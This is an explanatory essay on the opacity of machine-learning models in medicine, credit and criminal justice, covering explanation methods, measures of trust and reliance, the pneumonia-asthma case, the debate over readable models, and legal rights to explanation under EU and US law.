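# Opacity and trust in machine-learning decisions: how knowledge, time pressure and mental effort shape what people make of a model's output

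## What makes a model opaque, and when is trust in it appropriate?

In machine learning, a program learns a pattern from past examples and applies it to new cases. Doctors, lenders and courts consult the resulting models for the probability of a disease, a credit score or an estimate of whether a prisoner on parole will reoffend. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that the person concerned cannot tell how or why the model produced its output. Critics argue that opacity makes decisions unreliable, leaves nobody accountable for them and discourages people from using the models. They usually propose adding an explanation, which is information presented with an output that gives reasons for it. A research field called explainable AI, or XAI, has emerged to provide such explanations.

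Suppose a doctor on a night shift opens a patient's record and sees that a risk model puts his chance of deteriorating within 24 hours at 35%. She examined him an hour ago and thought he looked stable. The record gives no reasons for the estimate, so she cannot tell why it is 35%, but she still has to decide whether to call the intensive-care team, who are busy, or leave him until morning.

### Three sources of opacity

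Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) describes three sources of opacity, and the doctor may face all of them at once. One is secrecy, which can make even a mathematically simple model opaque. The company that sold the model may treat its formula as a trade secret, or a public agency may hide the signals its fraud detector uses so that fraudsters cannot evade them. Because somebody knows how the model works but will not say, the remedy is disclosure. The company or agency can be required to publish the details or, where publication would help cheats, to show them to an independent auditor who keeps them confidential.

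Lack of technical knowledge is a different obstacle. If the company put all its code online, the doctor, who reads charts and scans rather than code, still wouldn't understand it. Training would help her, and so would a colleague who can read the code for her.

A model can be too complex to understand even when its code is public and the reader is an expert. It may combine hundreds of inputs through millions of fitted numbers, few of which correspond to any concept a doctor uses. Its developers can inspect every multiplication and still have no usable account of why a particular patient scored 35%. They can build a simpler model or compute some kind of explanation for the one they have.

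A remedy for one source of opacity does little for the others. Publishing a neural network's millions of numbers ends the secrecy but does not help a doctor understand how it works, and a course in statistics will not give her access to a trade secret. Explanation methods mostly address complexity. They help only partly with a lack of technical knowledge, since a reader has to know what a feature weight is before she can use one. Opacity therefore depends on the person as much as on the model. A "black-box model" is one whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose workings that person cannot follow, so the same model can be a black box to the doctor but not to the engineer who built it.

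### Kinds of explanation

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish global explanations, which describe a model as a whole, from local ones, which concern a single output. The doctor wants a local explanation of why the model gave 35% for this man.

The most common way to explain a model's output is with feature weights. A feature is one input, such as the patient's age or his lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), and its weight measures how far it pushed the output up or down. One of the two common methods for computing these weights is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, counting the copies closest to the real record most. The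 terms of that sum are the explanation. For a text, LIME leaves out words instead of altering measurements, and the software highlights the words that mattered most.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose the model's average output over all patients is 10%. Knowing only this patient's lactate would move it to 25%, knowing only his age would move it to 14%, and knowing both gives 35%. Lactate adds 15 points if it enters first and 21 if it enters after age, so SHAP credits it with the average, 18. Age adds 4 points if it enters first and 10 if it enters second, so its credit is 7. The credits sum to 25, the difference between the model's average output and its output for this patient. With many features, SHAP averages over every possible order. This takes too long for most models, so software usually estimates the result.

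When the input is an image, such as a chest scan, weighting each pixel by its influence on the output produces a heat map, which colours the most influential regions of the scan. The map shows where these regions are, but not why they mattered. If the left lung is highlighted, the doctor still does not know whether its texture, shape or brightness influenced the output.

An explanation by similar cases compares the patient with a few others from the training data and gives their outcomes. Doctors often reason this way already. However, the model's measure of similarity may depend on features that no doctor would consider relevant.

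A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have altered the output. For example, with a lactate of 1.5 instead of 3.8, the score would have been under 20%. This may be the most useful form of explanation for people who have just been refused a loan, if they can make the change. Written rationales give reasons in ordinary sentences, and their attraction is that anyone can read them. They often come from the same language model that produced the answer.

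Finally, developers can avoid the need for a separate explanation by choosing an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read the whole calculation. A short scoring rule might give two points for high lactate, one for fast breathing and one for age over 75. The doctor could redo the sum by hand and look up the corresponding risk in a printed table.

That scoring rule is the model's actual calculation. Most other kinds of explanation come from software applied to the finished model, and they vary in how closely they reflect what the model does. LIME's weighted sum is a second, simpler model that imitates the first for cases close to one patient's, and the imitation can be poor. SHAP's credits add up exactly, but they summarise how the output responds to the inputs and omit every step in between. A counterfactual is true of the model if somebody has run the altered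 record through it, but it omits those steps too. Similar cases are part of the calculation in some models, which classify by comparison with stored examples, while for other models the software looks them up only afterwards. Written rationales carry the weakest guarantee, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its answer.

An explanation can be wrong independently of the advice it comes with. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) highlight work by Morrison and colleagues on correct outputs with incorrect explanations, and the reverse. Jacovi and Miller (2020) also note, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, that an explanation may describe a model's reasoning accurately, in terms anyone can grasp, and still omit what the user cares about.

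### Who needs to know what

Users' concerns about a model depend on their role. In Jacovi and Miller's example of a credit-scoring model, the loan officer risks lending to someone who will default, while the applicant risks being refused or charged a higher interest rate than she deserves. An explanation of the same score that reassures one may be useless to the other. Developers and auditors have different concerns.

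| | What they know | How long they have | What they need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The model and its data; seldom the ward or the bank | Days or weeks | Where the model fails, and how to repair it |
| People who use the advice | The task and the case in front of them; often little about the model | Seconds or minutes per case | Whether to act on this output |
| People decided about | Their own circumstances; often nothing about the model | One decision, with perhaps some weeks to contest it | Whether the decision was correct and fair, and what would change it |
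| Auditors and regulators | Testing methods and the rules; the model only as far as they have access | Weeks or months | Whether the model performs as its makers claim, and for whom it does not |

These entries are typical, with many exceptions (a radiologist may spend an hour on one difficult scan), but the differences are large enough to matter in design. A developer looking for a fault can spend a week studying feature weights for ten thousand patients and learn that the model relies on a variable it should ignore. The doctor has one patient, one list of weights and only a minute to read it. The applicant may have a legal claim to reasons but no access to the model.

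Not everyone who relies on a model has to understand it. Jacovi and Miller point out that an expert can check whether a model reasons as it should without being exposed to its mistakes, much as a teacher marks a pupil's work, and that others can then rely on the expert's verdict. A doctor who does so is, to that extent, trusting the people who examined the model.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

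Much of this literature takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in Automation*, which long predates current models. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable (quoted in Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022, *Trust and Reliance in XAI*). Lee and See argue that trust guides people's use of automation when a complete understanding of it is impractical, which is why the subject comes up wherever models are opaque. For example, a doctor who cannot follow a model's calculation uses her trust in the model to decide how far to depend on it.

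Trust involves risk by definition. Someone who can check a model's answer at a glance doesn't depend on the model and so doesn't need to trust it. Jacovi and Miller conclude that an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice, so it can be observed directly, whereas trust has to be measured through a questionnaire or an interview. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's recommendation because it still seems the best option available. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were then equally likely to rely on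 all of them. More recently, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.425 between people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system and their actual agreement with its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Asking people whether they trust a model is therefore not enough to predict what they will do with its advice.

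Some of the disagreement in this field may come from loose use of the word "trust". Scharowski and colleagues compare two studies that both set out to measure it. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, measured trust by how often they followed the machine, and found that some explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that explanations did not change it. The results do not conflict, because the first study measured behaviour and the second measured an attitude.

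Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the model. Jacovi and Miller define it relative to a "contract", a stated expectation of what the model will do, so a model can be trustworthy under one contract and not under another. For example, it may be accurate for adult patients but not for children, or accurate overall but unfair to one group.

People may trust a model that isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a user trusts a model because its interface is well designed. She will often be right, because companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and accurate models, but her trust would stay the same if someone made the model worse. They propose measuring how much people trust a model, secretly making it worse or better, and then measuring again. The amount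 by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. This test would be unethical with live patients on a hospital ward but is straightforward in a simulation, and a questionnaire given once cannot replace it.

Appropriate trust is a slightly wider category than warranted trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. A doctor who trusts a good model because its screen looks expensive has the right level of trust for a bad reason. If the hospital bought a worse model with the same screen, she would trust it just as much, and that could lead to harm.

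Jacovi and Miller describe two sources of warranted trust in a model. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies for her recommendations. Explanations can support this kind of trust, but only if the user understands the model's real reasoning and it matches what he already believes good reasoning looks like. A layman gains nothing from seeing a small, perfectly legible decision tree for a specialist's task, because he doesn't know what a sensible tree would contain. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's record, as when a patient trusts a doctor with years of correct diagnoses. It requires no explanation, but the cases in the record must resemble the cases to come, and a model tested on one hospital's patients may be used on quite different patients at another.

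A model's overall record can also hide what the user most needs to know, namely which kinds of case it handles well. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that does no better than a coin toss on average but is right more often for some kinds of case than for others. Its average accuracy gives no grounds for trust. But once an explanation has revealed the pattern, the model becomes useful without becoming more accurate, because a user can follow it where it does well and ignore it elsewhere.

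This counts against a common assumption in XAI research, that explanations should increase trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) reports that many studies make this assumption, and that researchers discussing the benefits of explanations tend to stress their use in confirming correct outputs and neglect their use in exposing wrong ones. Visser and colleagues also draw on psychologists who treat distrust as a separate dimension from trust, so that a person can have plenty of both. The doctor, for example, might consult the score every night and check it every time. They concede that distrust has received little empirical study, so the two-dimensional picture is more a proposal than a finding. But they are surely right that an explanation has done its job if it leads the doctor to reject a bad score, even though her trust went down.

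### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and overruling it when it is incorrect. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Lee and See called much the same failures in people's use of automation "misuse" and "disuse".

A doctor can't apply this definition at the bedside, because she learns whether the score was right only later, if ever. Some researchers therefore use a weaker standard. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as a tendency to rely on the system where it is more accurate than people are. Schemmer and colleagues discuss a similar, older proposal that a person who is right 50% of the time should always defer to a machine that is right 99% of the time. Whether this is good advice depends on the kind of errors the machine makes. If the errors are random,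 nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is always to defer to whichever is more accurate. If they follow a pattern, a person who learns it can do better than the machine by overruling it in the right places. Explanations can help only when the errors follow a pattern.

Schemmer and colleagues object to scoring people by how often they end up agreeing with correct advice and disagreeing with incorrect advice, because this mixes relying on the advice with already agreeing with it. If the doctor already thought that the patient would deteriorate and the model agreed, her final answer agrees with the model, but she did not rely on it. The researchers therefore ask people for an answer first, then show the advice, then let them revise. They count only the cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differed and one of them was right, and they derive two measures from these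 cases.

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. The measures are recent and have spread quickly. Raees and Papangelis found RAIR in 10 of their 22 studies and RSR in 9, while 16 measured the accuracy of the final decision. A drawback of the two-step procedure is that in ordinary work the score is often on the screen before the doctor has made up her mind. Someone who has just committed to an answer may also be slower to give it up.

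When the answer is a quantity instead of a yes or no, researchers often use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the doctor first estimated a 20% risk, the model's output was 35%, and she settled on 29%. She moved 9 of the 15 percentage points towards the model's output, so her weight of advice was 0.6. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. Weight of advice measures reliance, but it cannot by itself show whether that reliance was appropriate, because it does not account for the accuracy of the advice.

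RAIR and RSR have to be read together, and accuracy cannot replace them, as an invented example shows. A doctor judges whether each of 200 patients will deteriorate, then sees the AI's advice. Her first answer and the AI's advice are both right in 120 cases, only the AI is right in 40, only the doctor in 20, and neither in 20. She goes through all the patients twice, first without explanations of the advice and then with them, and has no memory of the first round during the second. When she and the AI agree, she keeps her answer.

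| First answers | Cases | Finally right, without explanations | Finally right, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Only the AI right | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| Only the doctor right | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Neither right | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 200 | 156 (78%) | 160 (80%) |
| RAIR | | 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70 | 36 ÷ 40 = 0.90 |
| RSR | | 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 | 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20 |

With the explanations, the doctor's accuracy rose by two points, but she caught only half as many of the AI's errors as before. She deferred to the AI more often, which gained her eight correct answers when it was right and lost her four when it was wrong. A hospital that measured only accuracy would miss this loss, and the explanations may have done more harm than good if those four were patients whose decline she had spotted unaided.

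She also got no better at telling good advice from bad. When she and the AI disagreed, explanations raised the share of cases in which she followed it from 70% to 90% when it was right, and from 60% to 80% when it was wrong. Both rose by 20 points, so she had only become more compliant. A doctor who accepted all the advice unread would also have scored 80%, the AI's own accuracy, while perfect judgement of when to switch would have brought her to 90%. By the strictest definition, which Schemmer and colleagues adopt, reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone, and this pair does not.

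Extra compliance improved accuracy here only because the AI was right in two out of three disagreements. If the numbers were reversed, so that the AI alone was right in 20 cases and the doctor alone in 40, and her habits stayed the same, explanations would lower accuracy from 75% to 73%.

Experimenters choose the mix of correct and incorrect advice themselves, and it is often far from what a working system would produce. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with 86% accuracy, but they picked the 16 reviews for each participant so that half the advice was wrong. They had good reason to, since it is hard to measure how well people catch errors when there are very few. But participants' accuracy in such a test is a poor guide to the accuracy they would reach in use.

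The pattern in the invented table also appears in real data. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature weights and a lower RSR than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow the advice more, with no measurable difference between correct and incorrect advice.

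## Does opacity make decisions less reliable, or harder to hold anyone to account for?

Critics of opaque models complain that the models' mistakes go unnoticed and that nobody has to answer for them. On the first point, they argue that a model can score well in tests for bad reasons, and that nobody can see those reasons if the model is opaque. When the model is then used in conditions where those reasons no longer hold, it fails without warning. Critics can accept that opaque models make fewer mistakes than simple ones on many tasks and still argue that those mistakes are harder to foresee.

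### The asthma rule

The best-known example concerns pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a project spanning several institutions tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the rest at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount, the most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so a coin toss scores 0.5.)

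The project also tried a system that produced written rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read its rules. One of them was that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team asked doctors about this at its next meeting, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually admitted asthmatic patients at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

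A hypothetical example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die if doctors sent them home, but only 5% die in intensive care, where nearly all of them go. Among other patients, 11% die. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly find that asthma goes with survival. But that prediction is accurate only while asthmatics receive intensive care. If the hospital uses the model to decide who can go home, asthmatics will get low risk scores, staff will send them home, and 20% of them will die.

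The model had learned which patients died under the care they actually received, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. Researchers test a model on patient records they kept out of its training, but here those records came from the same hospitals as the training records. Asthmatics in both sets survived for the same reason, so using the pattern raised a model's score.

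The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. It assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, since they were trained on the same kind of records. The developers could have fixed that by, for example, retraining the networks without asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the inputs. But they worried because they had no way of knowing what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. So the team chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the developers could correct that by changing a single number.

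No hospital used these networks, so they harmed no patients, and nobody measured how many dangerous patterns they contained. The case is a reason for caution, but it is little evidence of how common such faults are. Researchers could have tested how a network treated asthma without reading its internal workings, by running each patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the results. But they would have had to think of asthma first. The written rule revealed a problem that nobody was looking for, which a black-box model is much less likely to do.

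### Reading a model and repairing it

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of the project's patients with a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It has this form:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each *f* is a curve that the program fits to the data and a doctor can view on a screen. A term for two features, such as age and cancer, is a coloured grid. The model adds the terms to get a score, then converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score). A baseline score of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which raises an otherwise average patient's risk to about 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more point and brings the risk to 30% or more.

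The readable model was no less accurate for being readable on these records. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same records, which puts them roughly level with the readable model.

Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and this time the curve made it obvious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, which nobody had noticed in the original project. The researchers suspect that these patients also received early, aggressive treatment. From the curve for heart rate, they found that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal.

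An expert can repair such a model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve, but the repair is partly guesswork. Deleting the asthma term treats asthma as irrelevant, although doctors believe it raises the risk. Redrawing the curve means choosing how much risk to add, and the records contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive treatment to determine the amount. Related features among the model's 46 inputs, such as wheezing, may also carry some of the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves of the remaining features.

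The researchers also warn against treating the curves as evidence of cause. Risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. The first jump may reflect changes in people's insurance and habits when they retire. The second may reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact of the model. The researchers could see both jumps but could not tell what produced them. With asthma, the doctors already knew enough to recognise that something was wrong. Being able to read the model helps much less when nobody knows what a sensible curve would look like.

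A model can also be too large to read in full, even when each of its terms is readable. The same researchers built a model of this form to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, which is more than any doctor is going to read. Instead of going through the whole model, the researchers took three patients and looked at the six terms that added most to each one's risk.

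### Must a high-stakes model be readable?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that opacity must make decisions less reliable. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* rejects explanations that software adds to a black-box model afterwards. If such an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

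Rudin also argues that readable models are not generally less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial model that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and it can draw on more than a hundred inputs. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant's lawyer can see that these rules count being young and male against the defendant, and can object.

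The pneumonia records partly support Rudin. The newer readable model matched the networks on one set of patients, but nobody reports trying it on the set where logistic regression had trailed by 0.09. A team that insisted on a readable model in 1995 may have ended up with a less accurate one. The case for readable models is also weaker for scans and free text, because a single pixel or letter means nothing by itself, although Rudin and others have built partly readable models for images.

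Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable. They found no consensus, and no movement towards one over the six years the papers span. They cite Rudin's view that some black-box models appear to perform better because they overfit, meaning they learn quirks of the benchmark data that will not recur elsewhere.

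The philosopher Alex John London is the most prominent opponent in their review. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he argues that doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered its mechanism, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. Patients suffer and die when doctors choose the less accurate of two tests, so London thinks a preference for readable models needs a strong justification. He adds that theories about mechanisms are often wrong and careful trials are a better guide.

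In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often preceded sudden death. The explanation was plausible and doctors could follow it, but when a randomised trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs.

Blackman and Veerapen quote several replies to London, including that a model's accuracy may not carry over from one hospital to the next, as a drug's effect usually does. A model for detecting eye disease in diabetics surpassed specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting left many of the images too bad to grade. This is a sound reply to anyone who would accept a single test as proof, but it was a trial run in the hospital that revealed the lighting problem, and an explanation of the model's outputs would not have done so.

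Another reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it, even if she does not know how it works. If her patient is much older than the people in the trials, she can take that into account. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can do the same with a black-box model by comparing her patient with the people in its training data, if the developers publish who those people were. This works for age or ethnicity, but it would not have worked for asthma, because the pneumonia records included asthmatic patients. A doctor who checked would have found people like hers and felt reassured.

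Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend opaque models on more general grounds in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not anyone can see inside the process. People rely on memory and eyesight in this way without knowing how either works. Evidence that an algorithm is reliable can come from checks on its code and results, its stability when conditions vary, its past successes and failures, and experts' knowledge of the field. They argue that transparency cannot replace this evidence, because someone who uses a second program to explain the first must then ask why the second should be believed. This evidence is much like the basis for what Jacovi and Miller call extrinsic trust, which comes from a model's record.

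The difficulty is specifying which task the process is reliable for. The pneumonia networks reliably predicted deaths among patients who received the usual care. They were probably unreliable at predicting what would happen to an asthmatic sent home, and their success at the first task did not reveal this. Durán and Jongsma say that a doctor may be justified in believing an output and still have to work out whether acting on it is right for the patient.

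In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainability in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue against the usual remedy for opacity, which is to explain the model's outputs. They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors look for faults across many cases, but they don't think a doctor should be expected to judge from an explanation whether a single output is right. A heat map does not show why a region mattered, so she is likely to assume that the model relied on the same features she would have. They recommend thorough validation instead, on varied groups of patients and at hospitals other than the one that supplied the data.

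Ghassemi and her colleagues criticize single-case explanations convincingly, but their remedy would probably have missed the asthma problem. Doctors at a second hospital would also have sent asthmatics to intensive care, so the model would have passed there too. Rudin's remedy could have caught the problem, but so could explaining a black-box model for the purpose that Ghassemi and her colleagues allow. With today's methods, a developer could have computed feature weights for thousands of patients and seen that asthma was lowering the networks' estimates.

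### What tests miss and what explanations miss

A test on past records can measure how often a model is right about people similar to those in the records who receive similar treatment. It provides little evidence about small groups. If pregnant women had made up 1% of the 4,352 patients in the pneumonia test, there would have been about 44 of them, and about five would have died if their risk was average. A model that badly underestimated their risk would have lost almost no overall accuracy, and five deaths would have been too few to reveal the error.

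Past records also cannot show what happens once staff start acting on a model's output. The strongest evidence of that comes from a randomised trial that gives the output to some doctors but not others and compares how their patients fare. London's appeal to rigorous testing is most persuasive if he means this kind of test. But a trial of the pneumonia networks would have revealed the asthma problem only after doctors had sent asthmatics home and some had died. An average benefit across all patients could even have hidden those deaths.

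An explanation can describe a model correctly without showing whether its prediction is accurate. For the patient who scored 35%, high lactate contributed 18 percentage points and age seven. Both figures may be correct even if 35% is far too high for this man. Only the outcomes of many patients with similar scores can show whether about 35 in 100 of them deteriorate. An explanation also leaves out whatever the model never received. A seizure shortly before the blood sample could account for the high lactate, but it will not appear in a list of feature weights unless somebody recorded it as an input.

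Opacity makes decisions less reliable in one respect, by hiding faults that nobody thought to test for, especially those present in both the training and test data. For most other purposes, a good record on relevant cases is better evidence than an explanation. A hospital choosing between a black-box model with years of good local results and a readable model untested outside the laboratory would have reason to choose the black box, provided the results came from using it for the same decisions.

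### Reasons for the person refused

People can be left with no way to challenge a model's decisions even when the model is reliable. Someone who is refused a loan may want to know whether the lender had the facts right, whether it was allowed to use them, and what they could do to be approved next time. An explanation of the decision can be true without including any of this information.

In an Austrian case, a mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this rating, it gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. This could have been an accurate account of some calculation, but she could not tell from it why she had failed the assessment. The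 score even indicated very good credit.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should give CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

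In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, a point lawyers had disputed for years. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complicated the calculation, the agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

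The agency had also claimed trade-secret protection. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

Counterfactuals are useful to someone who wants to succeed next time, but less useful for contesting a decision. Suppose the agency tells CK she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years. She learns that waiting may help, but not whether the agency had the right moving date (which a separate part of the same GDPR article lets her check) or whether length of residence is a fair measure of her ability to pay €10 a month. If the agency instead told her she would have passed if she were ten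 years older, she could do nothing about her age, but she might have grounds to complain of discrimination.

The right also covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court partly closed one loophole by holding that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Enforcement is also slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the agency in her case had already told her enough. She went to court again, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

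American law is simpler on credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not say only that she fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

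For scoring systems, the official commentary on the regulation accepts a simple method. The lender works out the average points earned on each factor by applicants who only just passed, then reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. If she earned 20 points for card balances where they averaged 60, and 10 for length of residence where they averaged 35, those two factors go at the top of her list. Four reasons are usually considered enough.

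The method depends on a model that awards points separately for each factor. With a black-box model, the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution using something like SHAP, and two estimates may rank the factors differently. Even undisputed reasons can be of little use, because the commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can comply by writing "length of residence" in the letter. The applicant may guess that she has not lived at her address long enough, but she cannot learn from the letter how long would be enough.

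### Professionals who have to answer for a decision

The doctor has a different problem, because she will have to give reasons. Suppose the model gave her patient a low score, she left him until morning, and he died. His family will ask why, and her senior colleagues and a coroner may too. If she answers that the score was low, they will ask why she believed it. If she had known the score depended mainly on a normal lactate result, she could have checked when the nurse took the sample and found it was eight hours old. She wants reasons for the score partly so that she has something to check, and partly so that she can show afterwards that she checked it.

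Blackman and Veerapen argue that doctors don't need an explanation to do their duty. They compare black-box models with clinical guidelines, which doctors follow without working through the underlying evidence, and they object that many papers assume a doctor who uses a model uses nothing else. A doctor who knows how well the model did in tests, examines the patient and weighs the score with her other findings is hardly negligent. The comparison is fair in that doctors can use either a guideline or a model without working through the evidence behind it. But most guidelines state the conditions under which they apply, so a doctor can recognise a patient who does not fit, whereas with an unexplained score she has to work that out from the patient alone.

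Explanations can also shift blame. Without one, the doctor can say that she had no way to detect the model's error, and attention turns to the company that built the model and the hospital that bought it. If the screen shows the model's reasons, others may say that she should have noticed the fault, even if she had only a minute to read them and nine other patients to see. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for what an automated system did, despite having had little control over it. Records of what the model received, what it returned and what the doctor did next may help more than explanations in finding out who was at fault.

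The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties to both the companies that build high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and many that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed most of the rules for these systems. Its preamble blames delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. (It also softened a duty on organisations to make sure that their staff understand AI.) The articles that bear most directly on opacity now have these starting dates:

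| Article of the AI Act | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The developer makes a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and supplies instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| 14 | The developer designs the system so that people can oversee it, disregard or override its output, and stop it | The same dates |
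| 86 | The organisation that made a decision explains to the person affected what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were | On paper since 2 August 2026, for most of the listed uses |

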